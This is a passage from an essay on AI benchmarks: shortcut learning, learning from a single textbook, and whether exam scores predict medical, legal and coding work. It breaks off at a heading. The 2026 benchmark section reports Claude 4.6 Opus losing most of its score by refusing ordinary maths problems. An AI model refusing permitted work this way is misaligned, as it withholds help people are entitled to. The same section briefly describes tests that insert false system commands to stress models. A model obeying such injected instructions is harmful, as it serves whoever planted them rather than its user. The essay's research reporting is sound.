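A new exam stops a model from repeating answers it has seen, but a trick that works on one year's questions may work just as well on the next year's. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a trick a shortcut, meaning a rule that scores well on the usual tests but fails when conditions change.

They illustrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When they changed the layout, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position.

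Contamination can't explain this failure, since the network had never seen any of the new pictures. Different questions are needed to detect a shortcut:

| What the system learned | Questions from training | New questions of the same kind | New questions that break the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A shortcut | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The intended ability | Right | Right | Right |

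Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans had been reacting to tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number of taps. Testing Hans on new sums could not have exposed this as long as the questioner knew the answers.

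### Reading tests that needed little reading

In January 2018 a system from Alibaba scored 82.4 percent on SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, just above the human score of 82.3 percent. Each question comes with a passage from Wikipedia, and the answer is always a phrase in that passage. A system can therefore answer many questions correctly by finding a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date, near words from the question.

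Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already exposed this weakness in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They added a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but did not change the correct answer. For example, one system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence about a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 percent, while people's scores fell from about 93 to 80 percent. Jia and Liang did not test Alibaba's later system, but its score on the ordinary test can't show that it had overcome the problem.

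Some systems did well without seeing all of the input. One common task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) reported that a simple program given only the second sentence was right 67 percent of the time on a popular set of these pairs. The people who wrote the sentences had often used words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) reported that models that weren't shown the question still scored above 50 percent on 14 of 20 sets of simple artificial stories.

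Aristo's developers tried something similar with their science exam program. Given only the answer options, it scored about 38 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. If k is the share of questions whose options gave the answer away, and Aristo guessed on the rest, then

k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.38

which makes k about 17 percent. So the options alone could account for only a modest part of a score above 90 percent.

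The developers also increased the options from four to eight, choosing the extra ones to mislead Aristo. Its score fell by about 10 percent, while the score expected from guessing halved. These results are fairly good evidence that Aristo used the question. They don't show how, since a program that only matched words in the question to words in the options would also need both.

### The rise and fall of the Winograd schemas

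In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped would be hard to pass with tricks. In its best-known example, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" and must say what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in his 1972 doctoral thesis.

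The organisers would choose one sentence from each pair at random, so any rule that ignored the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, would be right only half the time. They also tried to exclude pairs that a web search could solve. For example, a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The remaining pairs seemed to require common sense about things like size, motives and gratitude.

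Ernest Davis, who later criticised school exams as tests of AI, wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recalled in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that several researchers had doubts early on. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that people would invent clever techniques for this one kind of problem without making progress on understanding. Eduard Hovy thought a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he later built the first system to do much better than chance.

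For several years the test seemed as hard as Levesque had hoped. The best of six systems in a 2016 competition scored 58 percent on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original schemas scored 57.1 percent in 2018. Kocijan's system reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another had reached 90.1 percent by November. Both 2019 systems used language models that their developers had trained further on similar sentences.

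Some of the schemas were easier than intended. Other researchers found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and "it" needs repairing, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. But a system that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only 57 percent. The systems of 2019 must have learned much more than that, though it may still have been patterns of language rather than knowledge of trophies and suitcases. Kocijan and colleagues also cited a study that blamed high scores on lenient scoring and leaks from the training data, and that found scores fell significantly after correcting for them.

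Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had not adequately tested common sense. They thought their main mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to as well. They also regretted not asking for explanations, which they had left out because nobody knew how to mark them. Even so, a version of the challenge became one of the conditions in a forecasting question about AGI.

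Their doubts about the test have held up better than their doubts about language models. A model can have an ability even if the test for it is poor. In 2022 they saw little evidence that models could use common sense consistently, but the leading models of 2026 get nearly all of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam right on a single try.

### School mathematics with the numbers changed

Researchers have since looked for shortcuts in general language models by altering questions that the models can already answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Apple researchers, turned 100 problems from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8k into templates and used them to produce 50 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. The solution steps stayed the same, so a model that understood the original problem should have been able to solve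 the other versions.

Another test added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Their results for six of the 25 models were as follows, in percent:

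| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training data. The middle column only weakly supports this. The stronger models' scores hardly changed, and with only 100 original problems, a score of 87 percent has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

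Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study with 20 of the smaller open models. They also noticed that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, which can cause arithmetic mistakes even when a model has chosen the right steps. To separate the two effects, they fitted a model of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + uᵢ + βV + δγ

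where p is the probability of a correct answer, α is a constant and uᵢ allows for the difficulty of template i. V is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, and γ measures the size of the numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms. The coefficient β then gives the effect of the alteration for numbers of the same size.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop without the term for number size, and only four of those eight still did with it. One of the eight, Phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic, which suggests it could choose the steps but not carry them out. Just two models had drops that the researchers could explain only by learned patterns.

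A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with so few original problems. But this is too little evidence for a general claim that language models cannot reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that the drops they reported would not be significant under a different test that other researchers proposed.

The irrelevant clauses are much stronger evidence of shortcuts. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them, and a fall from 95 to 63 percent is far too large to blame on chance or on slightly larger numbers. The length of the problems was not an obstacle for o1-preview either, since it still scored 94.0 percent on problems with two added clauses that did matter. It seems to have learned that every number in a school problem has a use, which is a good example of a shortcut because it is nearly always true in textbooks.

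Children learn shortcuts too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told French primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of them combined the numbers to get an answer.

### Medical questions without the familiar answer

Another shortcut on a multiple-choice exam is to recognise the option that usually goes with a set of symptoms. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". They altered 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

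All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6 to 83.8 percent, o3-mini from 95.6 to 79.4 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9 to 42.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, fell the least.

Bedi and colleagues argued that a model using clinical reasoning should have kept its score, because the reasoning was the same in both versions. But the altered version also requires more confidence. A candidate can answer the original question by choosing the best of four options without being sure of it, but has to be confident enough to reject the other three to answer the altered one. Exam questions often ask for the best next step, and a reasonable candidate might settle for the least bad option. The study had no human participants, so we don't know how many marks doctors would have lost.

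More than one shortcut could explain the drop. A model might rely on recognising the usual answer, or it might have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct. The second habit would lower its score here but wouldn't mean it knew less medicine.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed all the answer options. They gave 14 models questions from medical exams and question banks, and another model judged whether each written answer matched the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent.

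Guessing explains only part of this fall. If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 82.3 percent implies that it knows about 76 percent of the answers. Losing the chance to guess would lower the score by about 6 points, which leaves about 25 points of the fall unexplained.

Some of those 25 points probably reflect real dependence on the options, which suggest some answers and rule out others. But removing the options can also make a question less precise. When a question asks what a doctor should do next, several treatments may be defensible, and the options show which one the examiner had in mind. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it. Recall is closer to a doctor's job, though, because doctors have to think of the possible diagnoses themselves.

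Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the models to reconstruct each hidden question from its options. The strongest models did this for about a quarter of the questions, which may be a sign of contamination. But their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so a model can depend heavily on the options without having memorised the exam.

### How much of the ability is left

A model that relied only on a shortcut should do no better than chance once the shortcut stops working. The star-and-moon network fell to chance, as would a horse that could only read its questioner, but most of the language models did not. Even if o3-mini had originally earned every mark it lost on the medical questions by recognising a familiar option, 54 of its 65 correct answers would remain. GPT-4o solved 63 percent of the mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant clause, which it could not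 have done by guessing, because those problems are not multiple choice.

These drops are better explained by a mixture of understanding and shortcuts than by either alone. A model may have both a sound method and a shortcut that usually gives the same answer, and an altered question shows which one it used that time. Its ability can be real but fragile, just as a student who can solve equations but stumbles over badly worded problems still knows some algebra.

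Partial success on altered questions is good evidence that a system can do a task at all. But for someone who wants to rely on the system with unusual patients, the altered score may be more relevant than the original one. Bedi and colleagues made this point about Llama 3.3, whose score nearly halved after a change to the questions that didn't affect the medicine.

An altered question may just be a harder question, so it also matters whether people would have lost marks on it. Jia and Liang checked this and found that people's scores dropped much less than machines' did, which strengthens their evidence against the early reading systems.

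### What still trips the models of 2026

Changes of wording and layout now have little effect on some of the strongest models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 percent. Open models handled substitutions of meaning fairly well but did much worse on distorted text. Some, including Qwen3, scored zero on certain distortions.

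Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent on the same benchmark, mostly because it refused to answer. Counting refusals as wrong makes sense when measuring usefulness, but much less sense when measuring mathematical reasoning. Anyone who saw only the average might conclude that Claude was the weakest reasoner among the leading models.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used. The models were not the best of 2026, but they included o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled paraphrases, spelling mistakes and changes of format well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences and padding well. This suggests that the weakness Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2024 has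 shrunk, although a random extra sentence may be easier to ignore than one that seems relevant, such as their remark about five small kiwis.

All four models did badly in two situations. When Golsefid added conflicting instructions, such as a false system command, every model at some point fell below 80 percent of its normal score. This drop may have more to do with which instructions a model follows than with how it does arithmetic. The models also did poorly when a problem rested on an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of rejecting the premise. They were much better at detecting when a problem lacked essential information, so they were not simply answering everything.

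Calculating from an impossible premise looks like a shortcut that exams encourage, since nearly every exam question has an answer. Again, people do something similar. When Kelly and colleagues tested candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam, one asked about an event that never happened, and three of four people named a real treaty.

On the same exam, the top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries but about 86 percent on the strict measure, which requires 16 right answers for each group of questions. Much of this gap follows from the scoring rather than from shortcuts. A model that was right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right only 85 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the volunteers, who were right 90.8 percent of the time, would get all 16 right only 21 percent of the time. In practice, people would probably do better,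 since someone who has understood a question tends to give the same answer again.

A shortcut should also produce the same mistake each time. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions a model failed on all six recorded tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right, which looks more like random error. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake on a group of four versions, it usually failed only one, and models from different companies often failed the same one. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, although the researchers had checked that it followed the same logic as the others.

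More reasoning reduces some of these mistakes. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1 percent at low reasoning effort to 97.5 percent at high effort. On visual tasks, it rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. Extra reasoning can catch a calculation error, but it can't do much if the model has misread the image.

The clearest shortcut in the results was answering the familiar version of a question. Given a famous riddle with one condition changed, models sometimes gave the original's textbook answer. These mistakes, together with cases in which a model accepted a false premise, made up 8 percent of wrong answers, or about 0.8 percent of all answers. The rate for altered riddles alone must be higher, because most of the 544 questions had no famous original. Ordinary questions should produce fewer such mistakes, since the researchers chose these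 questions to make models fail. But 16 of the 18 models were released after the questions were written, and some of them still made this mistake.

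## Can a machine now learn a subject by reading its textbook?

A model that gives the stock answer to an altered riddle is relying on what it learned in training. A model that passes a biology exam is also relying on its training, so its score is poor evidence of how much it could learn from one biology textbook.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) notes that a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens, while developers trained the best open models of the time on 15 trillion, at least 150,000 times as many. A model trained this way has to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it. It can learn linear algebra, which people explain in lecture notes, forum answers and computer code all over the web, but it would struggle with a new branch of mathematics that exists only in a few textbooks.

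### What a fair test needs

The subject has to be missing from the training data, which DARPA's plan to keep it secret could not ensure. Testers can invent a subject instead. From the scores before and after the reading, they can then calculate a simple measure of learning:

g = (after − before) / (100 − before)

with both scores in percent. It gives the share of the missing marks that the reading supplied. A candidate who goes from 50 to 80 percent has gained 30 of the 50 missing points, so g is 0.6.

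The test also needs a limit on study. A time limit would work for students, but developers can always add processors, so a cap on computation is fairer for a machine. The questions must also require more than looking up answers in the text, or a search engine could pass.

In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave examples of such questions. In a children's story by Laura Ingalls Wilder, a boy called Almanzo asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook. Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket and shouts that he has, with $1,500 in it. He counts the money twice, then says with relief that the boy didn't steal any. Two of the questions are whether Mr. Thompson knew about the loss before Almanzo spoke and whether all the money was still there. The story never quite states either answer. Readers work them out because they know that people can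 drop things without noticing and that they check when they fear a loss.

Marcus and Davis wrote that no existing AI could reliably handle such questions. In November 2018 they tried some easier ones on a leading model. It correctly named the owner and the amount, but wrongly said Mr. Thompson had found the pocketbook. When they asked what was in it, the model answered "counted the money". They called computers "functionally illiterate" and said deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would not solve the problem. In their view, these networks match statistical patterns and never build a model of the people, objects and events in a story.

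*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) argued that the reading tests were also at fault, because researchers picked questions that looked difficult without first deciding what a reader ought to understand. For stories, the paper proposed asking where everything is, what happens when, how one event causes another, and why the characters act as they do. A nearly state-of-the-art system correctly answered only 20 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions of this kind. A textbook would need different questions, such as what each term means, when each rule applies and how to combine several rules.

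The prediction about deep learning has not held up well. GPT-4 correctly answered 86.1 percent of 4,609 questions about long articles and stories when Yang and colleagues supplied the text, compared with 51.3 percent without it, which makes g about 0.71. GPT-4 can clearly answer questions that depend on more than the wording, though this doesn't settle whether it builds the kind of model that Marcus and Davis had in mind. The complaint about reliability has held up better, since even the leading models of 2026 lose marks on Humanity's First Exam when they have to be right every time.

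### Two ways to study

A model can learn from a book placed in its context, the text available to it while it answers. Developers can also train the model on the book, which changes its weights (also called parameters).

When a model takes a book into context, it computes a key and a value for every token, both of them lists of numbers, and stores them. For each new token it then computes a query q and blends the stored values:

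y = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. The better a key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the output. When the model processes a question about friction, it can therefore draw directly on the paragraph that defines friction, without any change to its weights.

Keeping a book in a model's context takes a lot of memory. According to *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens, roughly a 300-page book. The model retains nothing from the text once the context is cleared. Models typically fail by overlooking or misapplying something in the text, and they do so more often as the text gets longer.

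Training on the book takes computation at the start, but afterwards the model can answer without the book. When this fails, it is usually because the model has learned the words but can't use them. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw this when they left a model's weights unchanged and trained a compact substitute for its stored keys and values, which they called a cartridge. When they trained the cartridge to predict the text itself, the model could recite the text perfectly but became worse at answering other kinds of question about it. Yang and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained the weights of a small Llama model on 265 articles and short books. The model then did worse on questions about them than it had before training.

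Both groups got much better results by first turning the text into something like a student's notes and exercises. Eyuboglu and colleagues had the model quiz itself about the text. They then trained the cartridge to reduce

D( p(answer | text, question) ‖ p′(answer | question) )

where p gives the model's probabilities with the text in context, p′ gives them with only the cartridge, and D measures how far apart the two are. On average, this matched the quality of having the whole text in context while using 38.6 times less memory.

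Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to list the people, places and concepts in each text, and then to write about how pairs and triples of them were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, or 350 times as many. Training the Llama model on the new tokens raised its score without the texts from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Giving the original model a search tool that fetched relevant passages raised its score to 60.4 percent, so training achieved about 80 percent of the gain from search. Training on repeated paraphrases of the texts helped much less.

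Rewriting helps even though it adds no facts. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that one page may connect A with B and another B with C, but training on them teaches the two connections separately. The model may never learn how A relates to C unless some text spells it out. In their mathematical version of this idea, accuracy eventually levels off, because rewriting can add only what someone could deduce from the book.

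These gains are real but modest, with g at about 0.28 for the Llama model. GPT-4 also did the hard part of the reading, so the experiment is better evidence that a small model can learn from a stronger model's notes than that it can study alone.

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) came closer to independent study, because models from the same family as the one being trained wrote the practice questions and answers. It split a text into separate rules or facts and paired each practice question with only those needed to answer it. In one test, a model had to price shopping carts using 30 discount rules, such as 15 percent off for senior citizens who spend at least $50. After training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got about 36 percent of the prices exactly right from memory, more than it did with all the rules in context. A Llama model of the same size got only 4.5 percent with the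 rules in context and 3.4 percent from memory after training. This kind of practice can't do much for a model that fails with the text in context, because the answers it learns from are ones it gave with the text in context.

### A language from one grammar book

In the best-known test of learning from a single book, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a 500-page grammar of Kalamang. Linguists had documented this language only recently, and very little text in it exists. The models translated between Kalamang and English well enough to suggest that they could learn a language from its grammar book.

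In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book the models were using. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its explanations separately. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the letters and words of the model's translation overlap with those of a reference translation.

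| Text supplied | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The example sentences make up less than a fifth of the book, but they accounted for all of the gain in translating into English and about 85 percent of the gain into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by presenting the example sentences with word-by-word glosses. Scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the supplied text, which is probably why supplying the explanations worked better than supplying nothing. A small translation model, trained for an hour on the example sentences, scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

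Gemini seems to have relied largely on the grammar book's translated examples. That is a bad sign for the textbook milestone, since a physics student who learned only from the worked examples would miss most of the book. But translating short sentences may depend more on vocabulary than on grammar. The original test also had only 50 sentences in each direction, and the grammar's author wrote it to describe Kalamang to linguists, not to teach the language. When Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, it did better with a short summary of the language's grammatical features than with the examples alone.

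Training has also had mixed results on Kalamang. Asawa and colleagues used a 50,000-token selection of the material and a slightly different score. Qwen3-8B scored 15.9 without study, 19.1 with a cartridge and 24.5 with their own method, but both methods scored lower than putting the selection in context. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the full book of 484,000 tokens, which was too long for their Llama model's context. The model scored 11 points higher with their cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens in context, so training may be most useful when the book doesn't fit.

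### Material that nobody could have seen

The Kalamang grammar is freely available online, so later models may have trained on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, avoided this by inventing a language, Camlang, and keeping its grammar book and dictionary private. They translated 47 everyday multiple-choice questions, such as how a cat could get to another continent, into Camlang. GPT-5 got about 96 percent right in English, but 47 percent in Camlang with the grammar and dictionary in context. On the Camlang version, guessing would get 17 percent, and a first-year linguistics student with the same two books got 87 percent.

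A single Camlang word can combine seven parts, and the spelling of each part depends on its neighbours, so looking up words isn't enough. "When you are answering" is one word, and none of its parts keeps its dictionary form. GPT-5 did slightly worse when it had to search the books as files. Liu and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and found that most correct answers came from matching words, although GPT-5 sometimes followed the grammar.

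The student took about 11 minutes per question, and GPT-5 took less than two. The sample is tiny and a linguistics student is not a typical reader, but chance can't explain a 40-point gap.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of material. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of a fictional country, altered scientific definitions and manuals for new products. They also wrote 1,899 tasks based on the documents. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 percent. According to *ContextGuard* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9 percent of a sample of 1,000 tasks when it wasn't given the documents, so nearly all of its successes depended on reading them.

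In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro detected that the manual contained no such command and refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the drone's number, the destination, and the airspace request that the manual requires. The response met two of the four criteria and got no credit.

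This strict scoring makes the results look worse than they are. A model must meet every criterion to solve a task, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If a model had an independent 92 percent chance of meeting each one, it would solve an average task about 23.7 percent of the time (0.92^16.6, before rounding the 92 percent). Errors are not independent, but a model could evidently get most of the details right and still fail three tasks in four. Some failures also had little to do with learning. About 35 percent of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke a formatting instruction, although 55 percent ignored something in the document and 62 percent misapplied something (one answer could do all three).

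Models did worst when they had to infer a law from data instead of applying one stated in the document. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1 percent of those tasks. Methods meant to help models learn from the documents have raised scores only a little. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1 to 25.8 percent when it used a set of skills extracted from each document beforehand. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods and found limited gains over supplying the whole document. These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models may do considerably better, although the newer GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1 on this benchmark.

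### How much of the milestone machines have met

Machines can now answer most questions about an ordinary text in front of them, including many whose answers the text never states. They can also learn some entirely new material from a document, but the best models of 2025 often missed or misapplied details that a careful reader would need. The least developed ability is remembering a book once it is no longer available. This has worked on small models, but only after other software expanded the book into a large set of exercises.

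Nobody appears to have published a full sequestered test, with an unseen subject, a textbook on it, a limit on study, and chapter-by-chapter exams for both machines and students. Camlang comes closest, but it covers one language with 47 questions, and it was open-book. MITRE's ten-year goal for a college textbook was 85 percent of human performance. On Camlang, GPT-5 reached about 54 percent of the student's score.

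A full test would be expensive, mainly because someone would have to write the textbook. The organisers would need to invent a subject, or find one too new to be in the training data, and then teach it to enough students for a fair comparison with the machine.

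## What did passing exams predict about work outside the exam room?

A hospital or law firm needs a model that can do the work, and hardly cares whether it learned the subject from one textbook or the whole web. Because people have to pass exams before they can practise medicine or law, it was natural to expect that a model that passed would be nearly ready for the same jobs. Testing this claim about predictive validity means comparing models' exam scores with work they have done.

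### Why licensing exams work for people

Doctors have to pass exams, but they also spend years in training treating patients under supervision. Their supervisors can see whether they ask sensible questions and get help when they need it. As Davis pointed out, exams leave out what everyone can do. They don't need to test whether a doctor who saw a patient this morning remembers the case this afternoon, because doctors normally do. Exams can instead concentrate on medical knowledge, which varies a lot between candidates.

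Let k be the chance that a doctor knows what is wrong and what to do, and r the chance that the doctor then handles everything else about the case properly. The chance p of dealing with the case well is roughly

p = kr

Among trained doctors, r is high and varies little, so differences in p come mainly from k, which the exam measures. If r is 0.95, a doctor with a k of 0.9 handles about 86 percent of cases well, and one with a k of 0.6 handles 57 percent well. A model with a k of 0.95 could outscore both doctors on the exam. But if its r is only 0.4, it will handle 38 percent of cases well, and its exam score won't show this because nobody designed the exam to measure r.

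### Patients who ask a chatbot

The best evidence on r in medicine comes from a randomised experiment led from Oxford and described in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the right course of action, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

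Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to act as if they had these symptoms at home. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose actions about equally well, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the answers in the chatbot groups named a relevant condition, then about 47 percent of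 the control group's answers did.

In the formula, k was 0.949 for naming a condition and r was no more than about 0.36. The transcripts suggest why r was so low. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7 percent of the time on its own but in only 65.7 percent of its conversations with users, often because people had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those.

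People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The advice could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

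A written medical exam question gives the relevant facts, which its author has already picked out. Doctors have to get those facts by interviewing patients, who may not know which symptoms matter.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether exam scores predicted how well people did with a model's help. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and compared each model's score on a topic with its users' success on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. The models usually scored above 60 percent, roughly the human pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while its users succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. Replacing the users with a language model playing the patient didn't predict their results much better. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7 percent of the time, and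 they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

This is strong evidence that the questions didn't predict which scenarios would go badly. It can't show whether models with higher exam scores help people more, because there were only three models. All three also predate models trained to reason at length, and a newer one might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results with real users.

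Experiments with doctors had already found a similar problem. As Bean and colleagues recount, a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) found that a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues (2024), doctors who used a model did slightly better than those who didn't, but the model alone did better than either group. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that AI assistance did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, although the AI alone outperformed the radiologists.

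The models in those last two studies could diagnose from the information they received, so their test results reflected a real ability, but those results didn't predict how much a doctor would gain from using a model. Models have done better at writing. In other studies that Bean and colleagues cite, evaluators rated clinical documents written by models as equal to or better than those written by doctors. Summarizing a patient's records is also closer to answering an exam question, since the model gets all the material at the start.

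### Court filings and code

GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but bar candidates work from memory and from papers that the examiners supply, so they don't have to find real precedents in a legal database. Examiners can also assume that a lawyer who can't find a precedent won't make one up, but language models sometimes do. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers over a brief that cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

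That case is poor evidence that passing the bar means little for a machine, although it is often taken as proof. The lawyers filed the brief before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the model then behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, had failed the exam. A better argument for that view is that even a perfect bar score would not measure the risk.

Programming offers a more direct comparison. Most coding benchmarks run a model's code against a set of tests, but code that passes can still be hard to read or ignore a project's conventions. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, proposed the stricter standard of whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Each task gives the model a real issue from an open-source project, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The graders use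 hidden tests and a list of criteria written by a maintainer, which covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether its style fits the project.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest in its comparison. Much older models had reached 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which required only that the code pass the tests. FrontierCode's stricter standard probably explains some of the difference, but its issues are also harder, so we can't tell how much.

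### Whole paid jobs

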